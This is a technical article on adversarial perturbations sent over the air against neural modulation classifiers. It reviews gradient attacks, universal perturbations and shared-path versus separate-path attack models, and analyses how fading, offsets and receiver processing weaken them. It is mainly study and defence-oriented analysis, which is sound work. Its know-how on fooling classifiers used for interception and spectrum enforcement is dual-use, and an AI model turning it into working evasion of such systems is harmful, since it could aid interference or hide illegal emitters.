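# Adversarial perturbations sent over the air against radio modulation classifiers

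## What modulation classifiers do and how a perturbation attacks them

In radio, an adversarial perturbation is a weak waveform that an attacker computes and adds to a signal to make a neural network misidentify it. One target is the modulation classifier, a network that examines a short stretch of received signal to identify the scheme the transmitter used to encode its data. Since 2018, researchers have fooled these classifiers in computer experiments by altering stored signal samples. An attacker in the field usually cannot access those samples and has to send the perturbation by radio, where the channel and the receiver fade, filter, delay and rotate it. Success on stored samples therefore doesn't show that a perturbation will still cause errors when sent over the air, which is harder to test.

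### Modulation and its blind identification

A transmitter sends information by varying the amplitude, frequency or phase of a steady carrier wave, and a modulation scheme is a fixed rule for doing so. The wave takes one of the scheme's permitted states for a short interval called a symbol. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) permits two phases, half a cycle apart, so each symbol carries one bit. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) permits four phases, so each symbol carries two bits. 16-QAM (quadrature amplitude modulation) permits sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase, so each symbol carries four bits, but the states are closer together and noise makes them easier to confuse. Different services make this trade-off differently. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists frequency-shift keying for Bluetooth and QAM for 4G and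 5G telephony.

A cooperating receiver knows the modulation scheme in advance or learns it from the protocol, but any other receiver has to work it out from the waveform. An interceptor needs the modulation before it can recover any bits. A reactive jammer, which transmits only after detecting a signal, can fit its interference to the scheme, and a spectrum regulator can use the label to help trace an unlicensed emitter. Modulation classification began in military work and spread to civilian surveillance of illegal signals, according to *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025). *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) describes how a blind listener detects a signal, isolates it in time and frequency, then classifies it. Because the listener isn't synchronised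 with the transmitter, it never isolates the signal exactly.

The network's input is a list of complex numbers. The receiver compares the incoming wave with its own reference oscillator and records two components at each instant, one in phase with the reference (I) and one a quarter-cycle away (Q). Together they form the complex sample I + jQ, whose length gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. An ideal BPSK signal, sampled at the centre of each symbol, lands on two points on opposite sides of the origin.

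O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, fed complex radio samples directly into a convolutional network, where earlier systems had first computed statistics designed by experts. Each window held 128 samples, entered as 256 real numbers in two rows. At about a million samples a second, a window covers 128 microseconds of signal, or 8 to 16 symbols. The network returns a score for each of eleven modulations, and the modulation with the highest score becomes the label. Accuracy stays below 100% even without an attacker, because some windows fit more than one modulation. A short burst of 8PSK, which has eight phases, may happen to use only the four it shares with QPSK, and a pause in speech leaves both AM and FM broadcasts with little more than a bare carrier.

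Much of the attack literature uses two public datasets published by DeepSig. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) introduced RadioML 2016.10a, which holds 220,000 windows of 128 samples from eleven modulations. All of its signals are synthetic and were passed through a simulated channel. RadioML 2018.01A has about two million windows of 1,024 samples from 24 modulations, and DeepSig describes it as containing both synthetic signals and over-the-air recordings. DeepSig now offers its datasets for "historical and educational usage" and advises researchers to collect their own real data.

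### How a gradient yields a perturbation

Training a classifier means adjusting its internal parameters θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the scores for input x disagree with the true label y. The attacker reverses the roles, leaving θ fixed and changing x so that the loss rises. The gradient of the loss with respect to x shows how. For a window of 128 complex samples it is a list of 256 slopes, one for each number in the input. If the perturbation r is small, the loss changes by approximately the inner product of r with this gradient, and among all perturbations of equal power the one that points along the gradient increases that product most. This is the fast gradient method:

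$$r = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \rVert_2}$$

Here ε sets the size of the perturbation, and its square is the perturbation's energy. To push the classifier towards a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and reverses the sign. Radio researchers also use a similar method, the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It keeps only the sign of each slope, so it moves every input number by the same amount.

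A single step along a straight line is a crude search, and later attacks take many steps. In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their defence against projected gradient descent, which here took ten small gradient steps within a size limit, and AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks. The optimisers have improved a good deal since 2018, but these tests, on RadioML 2018.01A, still added the perturbation directly to the stored input.

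To use the formula, the attacker needs both θ and x, the samples that the classifier is about to process. An attack that uses θ is called "white-box". Without θ, a "black-box" attacker can train a substitute network and compute the perturbation on that, though it may not carry over to the target classifier. A transmitter that perturbs its own signal knows what it is sending, but an outsider would have to observe the signal, compute a perturbation and transmit it before the classifier's input window closed. A universal perturbation removes the need to know x. It is one fixed waveform, prepared in advance, that causes errors on most inputs to which the attacker adds it, but it usually needs more power than a perturbation computed for a specific input.

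### The 2018 attack and its power ratios

Work on adversarial attacks against modulation classifiers starts with Sadeghi and Larsson's *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018). They attacked VT-CNN2, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on RadioML 2016.10a. For each input, their algorithm computes a gradient direction towards each of the eleven classes, uses bisection to find the shortest step in each direction that changes the label, and keeps the shortest of these steps.

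"Cheapest" needs a unit. In image research the usual test is whether a person notices the change, which means little for a radio signal, so Sadeghi and Larsson measured power instead. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides signal power by noise power. To this they added the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) and the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). In decibels, where multiplication becomes addition,

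$$\text{PNR} = \text{PSR} + \text{SNR}$$

Flowers and colleagues instead reported Es/Ej, the signal's energy per symbol divided by the perturbation's. Because the signal and perturbation last equally long, Es/Ej is the inverse of the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). In decibels, the two have opposite signs, so a higher Es/Ej means a weaker attack.

A signal with an SNR of 20 dB and an Es/Ej of 10 dB has 100 times the power of the noise and 10 times the power of the perturbation. The perturbation therefore has 10 times the power of the noise, which is a PNR of 10 dB, or the SNR minus Es/Ej in decibels. Sadeghi and Larsson count a perturbation as nearly imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB, meaning it is no stronger than the noise. This perturbation is 10 dB above that limit, although it has only a tenth of the signal's power. At an SNR of 10 dB, the same Es/Ej would put it exactly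 at the limit. Noise levels are not always directly comparable between papers, because some give them as Es/N0, the energy per symbol over noise density. With eight samples per symbol, Es/N0 is about 9 dB higher than an SNR computed sample by sample over the full sampled bandwidth.

At a PNR of 0 dB, Sadeghi and Larsson's input-specific perturbations made VT-CNN2 misclassify every example at all three SNRs they plotted. To make a universal perturbation, they computed the gradient directions for a batch of inputs, stacked them in a matrix and took its first principal component, the single direction that best captures what the gradients have in common. This took 0.3 seconds with 50 inputs, compared with 20 to 30 seconds for an earlier method from image research. At a PSR of −10 dB, the universal perturbation cut accuracy by half, far more than Gaussian noise of equal power did.

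To test a weaker attacker, they then computed the universal perturbation on a substitute network of a different design and shifted it by a random number of samples before adding it to the signal. It still lowered the classifier's accuracy nearly as much. The shift was circular, so samples pushed off one end of the window came back at the other. A transmitter repeating the waveform without a pause would produce the same effect, so this is a fair first test of an attack that isn't synchronized with the signal.

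However, it tests nothing else about transmission. Sadeghi and Larsson describe an attacker who transmits, but they compute x + r in software, adding the finished perturbation r to the classifier's input x at full strength and in the intended phase. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) calls this the best case for the adversary and impractical in realistic channels. The 2018 figures are best read as a measure of how fragile the classifier is, not of how much of that fragility an attacker could exploit over the air.

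### Where the attacker stands

Flowers and colleagues, at Virginia Tech, sorted attacks by where the perturbation joins the signal. In a direct-access attack, the attacker adds it inside the receiver, after all channel effects, as in the 2018 experiment. In practice, the attacker would have to compromise the listener's signal-processing chain to do this.

In a shared-path attack the communicating transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal before sending it. Write s for the transmitted signal, H for the effect of the channel between transmitter and classifier, and n for noise. The classifier then receives

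$$H(s + r) + n$$

When the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal, the two stay aligned because they take the same route, but the intended receiver also gets the perturbation and may make more bit errors. Flowers and colleagues call this "self protect", and the motive is privacy. *A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (2024) describes a military case where units perturb their own transmissions so that opposing forces cannot identify the modulation and intercept the messages. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) has the same aim, but its experiments use stored signals from another public dataset, HisarMod2019.1, and involve no radio path.

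A separate-path attack uses a second transmitter with a channel of its own, G, and the classifier receives

$$Hs + Gr + n$$

Some papers call this "cover" and others "smart jamming". The second transmitter may be hostile to the communicating pair or allied with it. Flowers and colleagues, for example, imagine one unit protecting several small devices with no spare power. Either way, the attacker loses the alignment that a shared path provides, so the perturbation can arrive early or late, rotated in phase relative to the signal, and weaker or stronger than planned. A PSR quoted for such an attack means little unless readers know whether it refers to the power leaving the attacker's antenna or the power reaching the classifier.

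### Comparing simulation with transmission

Titles do not reliably show whether an experiment involved real transmission. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (2020), an earlier conference paper by Kim and colleagues, reports simulation results. Flowers and colleagues also use "over-the-air" for attacks in which software adds the noise and frequency errors. In this literature, the term often means only that the perturbation passes through some model of a channel. Such an experiment is a simulated-channel test, whereas a radiated test sends the waveform between real antennas.

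Accuracy under attack can mislead on its own, even when signals are radiated, because transmission lowers accuracy with no attacker present. In *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, O'Shea, Roy and Clancy (2017) radiated signals between two software-defined radios (radios whose signal processing runs largely in software) placed almost side by side in a laboratory. Without retraining, networks that had scored 84% to 96% on synthetic signals scored 64% to 80% on the radiated ones. The best network went from 94% to 87%. That is above the 64% to 80% range, so it presumably includes the retraining of the final layers that the paper also describes.

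The simulation-to-air gap allows for this by comparing losses of accuracy. With A for accuracy,

$$\text{gap} = (A_{\text{sim, clean}} - A_{\text{sim, attacked}}) - (A_{\text{air, clean}} - A_{\text{air, attacked}})$$

A positive gap means that the attack reduces the classifier's accuracy less after transmission than in simulation. Suppose the clean accuracies are 94% in simulation and 87% on the air, and an attack lowers them to 40% and 33%. The attack removes 54 percentage points in both settings, so the gap is zero. Comparing only the accuracies under attack would wrongly suggest that it works better on the air. The gap can also mislead when an attack drives accuracy to zero in both settings, because it would then be 7 points merely because the classifier had less accuracy to lose on the air. The gap can therefore be interpreted only alongside the two clean accuracies, and only when the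 classifier and the power ratios are the same in both tests.

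## How the channel and the receiver alter a transmitted perturbation

The channel weakens, delays and rotates a transmitted perturbation, and the receiver then filters and rescales it. These changes usually harm the attack less when the signal undergoes them too.

### The received signal on each path

Radio waves reach a receiver both directly and by reflection, so several copies of each transmission arrive with different strengths, phases and delays. Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, represent this as a filter with K complex coefficients. Apart from noise, the kth received sample is a weighted sum of recent transmitted samples:

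$$(h * s)[k] = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} h_i \, s[k-i]$$

The asterisk stands for this operation, called convolution. The coefficients stay roughly constant for the channel's coherence time, which is longer when nothing nearby moves.

Let x be the window of samples that reaches the classifier, with s, r and n again standing for the signal, perturbation and noise. With the channel written as a filter, the shared-path equation becomes

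$$x = h * (s + r) + n$$

The separate-path equation has one filter for the transmitter's channel, $h_t$, and another for the attacker's, $h_a$:

$$x = h_t * s + h_a * r + n$$

A shared path preserves the relative strength and phase of the signal and perturbation at every frequency. If the perturbation takes a separate path, the attacker has to know that path's channel, $h_a$, to predict what will arrive. The attacker also needs the phase and delay of the signal's channel, $h_t$, to line the perturbation up with a signal that someone else sent.

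Attackers can sometimes measure the channel between themselves and the receiver. In *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used real radio hardware to attack neural networks that serve a base station. Their attacker estimated the channel from the base station's transmissions, which works because a radio path behaves the same in both directions. An eavesdropper that runs a modulation classifier may never transmit, which would leave the attacker with no signal to measure.

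An over-the-air test by Restuccia and colleagues suggests how much a second radio and a second path can alter a waveform. They attacked a fingerprinting classifier, a network that tells individual transmitters apart by their hardware imperfections. It identified five genuine devices with 59% accuracy. Five other radios then replayed recordings of those devices and fooled the classifier only 30% of the time, compared with 20% when they sent their own waveforms. Restuccia and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the channel, but each replaying radio also added its own imperfections, and the test can't separate the two causes.

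### The first-order effect on the loss

The gradient that produces a perturbation can also serve to estimate how much of its effect survives. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the received window without the attack. Here its 256 slopes are paired into 128 complex numbers, with the slope for I as the real part and the slope for Q as the imaginary part. If $r_{\text{rx}}$ is the perturbation as it stands in the classifier's input, the loss changes by approximately

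$$\Delta L \approx \operatorname{Re}(g^{H} r_{\text{rx}})$$

The superscript H means that each element of g is conjugated before the products are summed. The result is the complex form of the inner product in the fast gradient method. Kim and colleagues use the same approximation but multiply the perturbation by a channel matrix.

With direct access, the fast gradient perturbation raises the loss by ε‖g‖. The retained fraction is the change in loss after transmission divided by ε‖g‖, so it is 1 for direct access. If the attacker aims r along g without allowing for the channel, a short calculation gives the retained fraction for each impairment.

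### Path loss, fading and phase

A path that multiplies the perturbation's amplitude by a also multiplies its first-order effect by a. Received power often falls in inverse proportion to distance raised to some exponent, and Kim and colleagues use 2.7 for urban cellular radio. If that exponent applies to power, doubling the attacker's distance reduces the received power by 8.1 dB and leaves 39% of the amplitude and of the first-order effect. The attacker can make up the loss by transmitting more power, but only if they know how large the loss is. If the signal and the perturbation share a path, both weaken equally, so the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) doesn't change, although both move closer to the noise level.

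Reflections that arrive within a fraction of a sample of each other combine into a single complex coefficient, and the variation in its amplitude and phase as people and objects move is called fading. Engineers use the Rayleigh model when no single path dominates. In this model, every phase is equally likely and the power drops more than 10 dB below its average about a tenth of the time. The Rician model adds one dominant path, usually the direct one.

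A phase rotation of θ turns each pair of components (I, Q) into (I cos θ − Q sin θ, Q cos θ + I sin θ). Its effect on a perturbation aimed along g is simple:

$$\operatorname{Re}(g^{H} e^{j\theta} r) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

A 60° phase error halves the perturbation's effect, and a 90° error removes it. Beyond 90°, the perturbation lowers the loss and so helps the classifier. At a carrier frequency of 5 GHz, the wavelength is 6 cm, so moving the attacker's antenna 1.5 cm towards or away from the receiver rotates the perturbation by 90°. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, argue that holding the phase steady would probably require close coordination with the communicating radios, so they rotate each perturbation by a random angle in their simulations.

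When θ is uniformly random, cos θ averages zero, and so does the first-order change in loss. Accuracy can still fall, because in a third of cases the received phase is within 60° of the intended one and the perturbation keeps at least half its first-order effect. The cases in which the perturbation lowers the loss do little to offset this, since lowering the loss on a window that the classifier already labels correctly doesn't raise accuracy. An attacker can also account for the unknown phase by optimising the perturbation over many random phases.

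On a shared path, the signal also rotates by θ. If the classifier gave every rotated version of a signal the same scores, its gradient would rotate with the input and the rotation would not weaken the attack. Training can bring a network closer to that behaviour. Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, rotated their training signals by random angles between −180° and 180° and found this "particularly crucial" for classifying signals received over a real radio link.

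### Frequency and timing offsets

No two free-running oscillators have exactly the same frequency. On a separate path, the difference between the attacker's carrier and the transmitter's makes the perturbation rotate steadily relative to the signal. Let f be that difference as a fraction of the sample rate. The perturbation turns by 2πf radians per sample, and over a window of N samples the different phases partly cancel. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly over the window, the average has magnitude

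$$\left| \frac{\sin(\pi N f)}{N \sin(\pi f)} \right|$$

If a perturbation rotates by f turns per sample, an attacker who chooses the best starting phase could retain at most about 0.97 of its effect over a 128-sample window at f = 0.001. If the phase is instead correct at the start of the window, the mean rotation is about 23°, and the retained fraction is 0.97 × cos 23°, or about 0.90. At f = 0.01 the perturbation makes 1.28 turns within the window, and the largest fraction the attacker could retain falls to about 0.19.

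A small offset disrupts the perturbation more over several windows than within one. At f = 0.001 the phase advances by 46° per window, so the mean rotation is 23° in the first window, 69° in the second and 115° in the third. From the third to the sixth window, the perturbation works against the attacker. With longer inputs, the same problem occurs within a single window. For 1,024 samples, the input length in RadioML 2018.01A, the magnitude at f = 0.001 is only 0.02.

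Offsets of this size are common. With a 5 GHz carrier and a 10 MHz sample rate, f = 0.001 is 10 kHz, or two parts per million of the carrier frequency, and ordinary crystal oscillators often differ by more. Sandler and colleagues avoided the problem in their radiated test by linking the two radios' clocks with a cable. The offset is less serious on a shared path because the signal and perturbation rotate together. However, even small offsets weakened the attack in simulated tests by Flowers and colleagues.

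Timing offsets, which Flowers and colleagues call "a near certainty", arise because the listener has to decide where each window begins. They give the example of an energy detector, which declares a signal present once the received power passes a threshold. A low threshold causes false alarms, but a high one makes the detector start late. A listener may also overlap windows to get several views of a signal, or skip some to save computation.

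A delay of m samples rotates a component of the perturbation at frequency ν, expressed as a fraction of the sample rate, by 360° × νm. Delay therefore affects low-frequency components less than high-frequency ones. At eight samples per symbol, a delay of half a symbol is four samples, which rotates a component at one-sixteenth of the sample rate by 90° and removes its first-order effect. The same delay does not change a component at zero frequency. When the perturbation travels on a separate path from the signal, this delay is relative to the signal. Kim and colleagues exclude it by assuming that the attacker is synchronised with the transmitter.

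When the signal and perturbation share a path, they stay aligned with each other, but both are shifted in the window from the positions the attacker used to compute the gradient. A window that starts four samples late also contains the last 124 samples of one perturbation and the first four of the next. How much this weakens the attack depends on the perturbation. The universal perturbation that Sadeghi and Larsson shifted in software lost little of its effect.

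### Multipath filtering

Echoes that arrive at least a sample or so apart no longer merge into one coefficient. They make the channel stronger at some frequencies and weaker at others. Take two paths with gains of 1 and 0.5, the second delayed by τ samples. The frequency response is

$$H(\nu) = 1 + 0.5\, e^{-j 2\pi \nu \tau}$$

The magnitude is 1.5 where the echo arrives in phase with the direct wave and 0.5 where it arrives in opposite phase, a ratio of 3, or about 9.5 dB. At a sample rate of 10 MHz, a one-sample delay corresponds to 30 m of extra path, so the response would be nearly flat for the same radio in a small room.

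For a perturbation aimed along g, the channel multiplies the effect at each frequency by the real part of H(ν), which lies between 0.5 and 1.5 in this example. A perturbation concentrated near a minimum of this factor loses half its effect. One spread evenly over the spectrum keeps its full effect on average, but the echo raises its received power by 25%, so it has about 11% less effect than a perfectly aimed perturbation of the same received power. The echo here weakens the attack much less than a large phase error on the direct path would. A stronger echo, or a channel with no dominant path, would reverse the sign of the effect at some frequencies.

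Models of the attacker's channel often leave out echoes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) assumes slow fading that is equal at all frequencies. Kim and colleagues use a diagonal matrix, which multiplies each sample by its own coefficient. A diagonal matrix applied to time samples can represent changes in strength and phase, but not echoes, which mix each sample with earlier ones.

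### What the receiver corrects

A receiver filters out energy outside the band of interest. The signals that Flowers and colleagues generated have eight samples per symbol and occupy about 17% of the sampled bandwidth. If a filter passed only that band and the gradient's energy were spread evenly over the full bandwidth, a perturbation along the gradient would keep about 17% of its first-order effect on the classifier's loss. An attacker who knew the filter could raise that to about 41% by putting all the perturbation's power inside the band.

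The analogue-to-digital converter then rounds each sample to one of a limited number of levels. An 8-bit converter covering the range from −1 to 1 has levels 0.008 apart, so a perturbation of amplitude 0.1 spans about 13 of them. With 4 bits the levels are 0.125 apart, which is more than the perturbation's amplitude. Rounding therefore matters mostly for coarse converters, or when a strong neighbouring signal makes the receiver reduce its gain.

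Many classifiers also rescale each window to a fixed average power, as Flowers and colleagues do. This reverses the path loss when the signal and perturbation share a path. If they arrive by separate paths, rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, so a perturbation that arrives too weak relative to the signal stays too weak.

Synchronisation and equalisation go further. Suppose the transmitter's carrier differs from the receiver's by $f_t$ and arrives with phase $\theta_t$, while the attacker's values are $f_a$ and $\theta_a$. A synchroniser that locks on to the legitimate signal removes $f_t$ and $\theta_t$ from everything it receives. The signal then stands still, but the perturbation keeps an offset of $f_a - f_t$ and a phase of $\theta_a - \theta_t$, the same differences as before the correction. An equaliser compensates for multipath by dividing the received spectrum by the transmitter's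 channel. With capital letters for spectra, the result is

$$\frac{X}{H_t} = S + \frac{H_a}{H_t} R + \frac{\text{noise}}{H_t}$$

After equalisation, the perturbation is still multiplied by $H_a/H_t$, the attacker's channel divided by the signal's channel, which the attacker may not know. If $h_t$ is the two-path channel with gains of 1 and 0.5 and the attacker's channel is flat with a gain of 1, the equaliser multiplies the perturbation by between 0.67 and 2, depending on frequency. It amplifies the perturbation most at the frequencies where the signal was weakest. On a shared path, $H_a$ equals $H_t$ and the ratio is 1, so a good equaliser restores the perturbation along with the signal and removes distortion that might have protected the classifier.

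An attacker can target the correction itself. Wi-Fi receivers estimate the channel from a known training sequence. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the attacker transmits during that sequence, so the receiver's estimate becomes the true channel plus a term that depends on the perturbation and the attacker's own channel.

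These corrections are routine when the protocol is known. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) synchronise and normalise each packet and compensate for its frequency offset before passing it to the network. They add their perturbations after this processing, in a direct-access attack, so their success rates don't show whether a perturbation added earlier would still work. Liu and colleagues instead made the receiver's processing steps differentiable so that they could compute gradients through them and design perturbations that still worked after processing.

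A blind modulation classifier may filter the signal and normalise its power but apply none of the other corrections. It has no known training sequence, and many methods of recovering phase without one require knowing the modulation, which the classifier has yet to identify. When Sandler and colleagues recovered timing and phase to count bit errors, they compared the received samples with a stored copy of the transmitted signal, which an eavesdropper wouldn't have. Without correction, the signal and the perturbation each reach the network with their own offsets.

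### Where the linear model fails

All these fractions assume that the gradient stays constant as the perturbation is added. Neural networks are nonlinear, so this assumption is often false at realistic attack powers. In one direct-access example from Flowers and colleagues, a 16-QAM signal was misclassified once the signal-to-perturbation ratio (Es/Ej) dropped below 30 dB. But at the strongest perturbation settings, the network again classified it within the QAM family, with 64-QAM scoring only slightly above the correct 16-QAM, so some path loss might have helped the attack. The label also changes only when the scores cross a decision boundary, so a retained fraction of 0.9 could restore the correct label for many windows or for none.

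The gradient also depends on the input, so an attacker who computes it from the transmitted signal s gets a different gradient from one who uses the faded, noisy signal that the classifier receives. For the same reason, cos θ does not reliably predict the retained fraction on a shared path, where rotation changes the signal and therefore the gradient. That fraction would be 1 for a network unaffected by phase, but finding it for a real network requires running the network on rotated signals. Even a perturbation with no first-order effect may raise the loss through the loss function's curvature.

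Simulations of a related target suggest that impairments tend to weaken attacks without eliminating them. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) used universal perturbations, transmitted at a PSR of −6 dB, to attack receivers in which a neural network decodes the message. After subtracting the errors that each simulated channel caused without an attack, they found that the perturbations still added errors under Rayleigh fading, frequency offset, timing offset and path loss, though fewer when the path loss was severe. The size of these effects may differ for modulation classifiers, which identify a signal's modulation rather than decode its message.

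## Virginia Tech's simulated tests of noise, frequency and timing errors

In 2019 Flowers and colleagues measured how well an attack on a modulation classifier works despite noise and frequency and timing offsets. They studied a shared-path attack meant to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper. They ran all their tests on a simulated channel with no fading, echoes or second transmitter.

### The attacker and the simulation

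The threat model classifies attackers by their goals and knowledge. Lowering the classifier's confidence is the easiest goal, causing any wrong label is harder, and causing a particular wrong label is usually hardest. Attackers' knowledge ranges from the network's parameters to only the labels it gives the signals they submit. Radio attackers may also control where they send their energy. For example, a jammer with a directional antenna could aim a perturbation at the eavesdropper with little effect on the intended receiver. Flowers and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the network's parameters and wanted to cause any wrong label, but had no directional antenna. They described separate-path attacks but left testing them to later work.

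They generated the signals in GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for software-defined radio, by encoding random bits as BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM at eight samples per symbol. They then used PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to compute a perturbation for each window with the fast gradient sign method. The sign of the gradient has real and imaginary parts of ±1 at every sample, so its energy is 2 per sample and 16 per symbol. With the signal's energy per symbol set to 1, the step size for a chosen Es/Ej in decibels is

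$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{10^{-(E_s/E_j)/10}}{16}}$$

At 10 dB this gives 0.079. The scaled perturbations were joined end to end into a continuous waveform, which the transmitter added to its signal. The simulation then applied noise and, in some tests, a frequency offset, and passed the result to two receivers. The intended receiver had perfect symbol and frame timing and demodulated the signal so that the researchers could count bit errors. The eavesdropper cut the signal into windows and classified each one.

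Flowers and colleagues used the 2016 design by O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy for the eavesdropper, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, but lengthened the filters to seven samples. They trained it on two synthetic datasets. Dataset A was RadioML 2016.10a. Because it contains only small frequency offsets and a single window length, they generated Dataset B themselves, with five modulations (the four above and 64-QAM), windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples, an Es/N0 of 0 to 20 dB, and frequency offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate in either direction.

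### The direct-access baseline

With direct access and no added noise, a perturbation at an Es/Ej of 10 dB lowered the Dataset A network's accuracy below the 9% expected from random guessing among eleven classes. Gaussian noise had to be about 8 dB stronger, or six times as powerful, to have the same effect.

A better optimiser can outperform this baseline. The Virginia Tech thesis *Enhancing Communications Aware Evasion Attacks on RFML Spectrum Sensing Systems* (DelVecchio, 2020) describes direct-access tests of an iterative version of the method. At Es/Ej values between 0 and 15 dB, it matched the single-step attack with about 10 dB less power. Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder. When the true signal was QPSK or a form of AM, the classifier chose most target labels less than half the time until the perturbation was about as strong as the signal.

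Of the eavesdropper's three networks trained on Dataset B, the one with the longest window, 512 samples, was the most accurate without an attack. It lost that lead once Es/Ej fell below 55 dB, where the perturbation is still extremely weak. Below 15 dB the order reversed completely, and the 128-sample network was the most accurate. Flowers and colleagues had expected this, since a longer window admits more of the perturbation's energy as well as more of the signal's.

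### Noise added after the perturbation

Sadeghi and Larsson's signals also contained noise, but their algorithm computed each perturbation with that noise already in the input. An attacker who transmits must choose a perturbation before the receiver adds noise. A perturbation barely large enough to change the label is then a poor choice, because the noise can easily push the input back across the classifier's decision boundary.

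Flowers and colleagues first examined single windows, repeating each test 1,000 times with fresh noise. For a BPSK window attacked at an Es/Ej of 10 dB, noise at an Es/N0 of 17 dB restored the correct label in at least a quarter of the trials. At an Es/N0 of 13 dB, where the noise had about half the perturbation's power, the scores favoured BPSK on average. A QPSK window also became more sensitive to noise in this range, but its label stayed wrong. The 8PSK and 16-QAM windows did not become more sensitive. This weakens the case for a defence from image research that repeatedly adds noise to an input and treats unstable labels as a sign of attack.

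A larger test, with ten thousand trials at each noise level, confirmed that noise weakens the attack on BPSK. At an Es/Ej of 8 dB, an eavesdropper with a clean copy of the signal misclassified it nearly every time, but one with an Es/N0 of 10 dB got it right 20% of the time. The transmitter would have to strengthen the perturbation to an Es/Ej of 4 dB to bring accuracy to zero more generally. Flowers and colleagues conclude that noise hurt the attack for three of the four modulations. The evidence for 16-QAM is weaker than for the others, because accuracy on unattacked 16-QAM also rose slightly at SNRs around 10 dB.

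The attack is therefore often most effective against the eavesdropper with the best reception. A distant listener may be harder to fool with a perturbation, although noise already makes the signal it receives harder to classify. Flowers and colleagues suggest that a transmitter may do better against such a listener by lowering its power or steering its beam away.

### Small frequency and timing errors

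For the frequency test, the Virginia Tech researchers used the 128-sample network trained on Dataset B because it had learned to tolerate offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate. Its accuracy on clean signals held steady across that range. An offset of 0.1%, the smallest they tried, raised its accuracy on attacked signals by about 10% at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB.

The signal and perturbation share a path, so a frequency offset rotates them together without misaligning them. But the network then receives a rotated version of the input the attacker used to compute the gradient. At an offset of 0.1% of the sample rate, a full turn takes 1,000 samples, or about eight windows. If the rotation continued from one window to the next, as the paper's channel equation implies, windows reached the classifier at almost every phase even with this small offset. The loss may therefore come more from the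 unknown phase at the start of each window than from the drift within it. Matching the carrier frequencies more closely would not prevent this unless the phase also stayed fixed.

Timing errors weakened the attack more. Flowers and colleagues shifted the point at which the eavesdropper began cutting the signal into windows, this time using the network trained on Dataset A. Accuracy on clean signals hardly changed, but at an Es/Ej of 12 dB, a shift of four samples (half a symbol) raised accuracy on attacked signals by 20%. The two tests used different networks, so the 10% and the 20% can't be added to predict the errors' combined effect.

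The researchers tried shifts of up to 127 samples and found that the attack didn't weaken significantly further beyond eight samples, the length of one symbol. They don't explain this plateau, but the structure of the signal suggests a reason. A shift moves each symbol within the window together with the perturbation computed for it. Shifts of one to seven samples move the symbol centres to places the attacker hadn't planned for. A shift of nine puts the centres in the same places as a shift of one, with a neighbouring symbol in each. Shifts of up to eight samples therefore cover every alignment between the symbols and the window.

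That accounts for the lack of further damage, but not for why a shift of exactly eight samples fails to restore the attack. This is probably because the network's fully connected layers give each position in the window its own weights. A perturbation computed for one symbol's position only partly suits the next, and the remaining effect comes from the parts of the perturbation that work at any position. The joins between perturbations seem to matter little. After a shift of 64 samples, the window contains half of one perturbation and half of the next, but the attack does about as well as after a shift of eight.

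### Using the fragility to detect an attack

Flowers and colleagues propose that an eavesdropper could use these results to detect a perturbation, and perhaps recover the correct label, by classifying several copies of a signal, each with a slightly different timing or frequency offset. This multiplies the computation for every signal, which may be too much for a small receiver that has to work in real time.

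Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, proposed detecting attacks statistically. In their scenario, a transmitter disguises BPSK as another modulation to escape a reactive jammer, and they take the jammer's side. The reported attack has direct access to synthetic DeepSig signals with no channel in between, although the paper's subtitle refers to the attack's "physical robustness". On four modulations, the fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy from 99.88% to 48.15%. Retraining the network on attacked signals raised its accuracy under the same attack to 76.59%.

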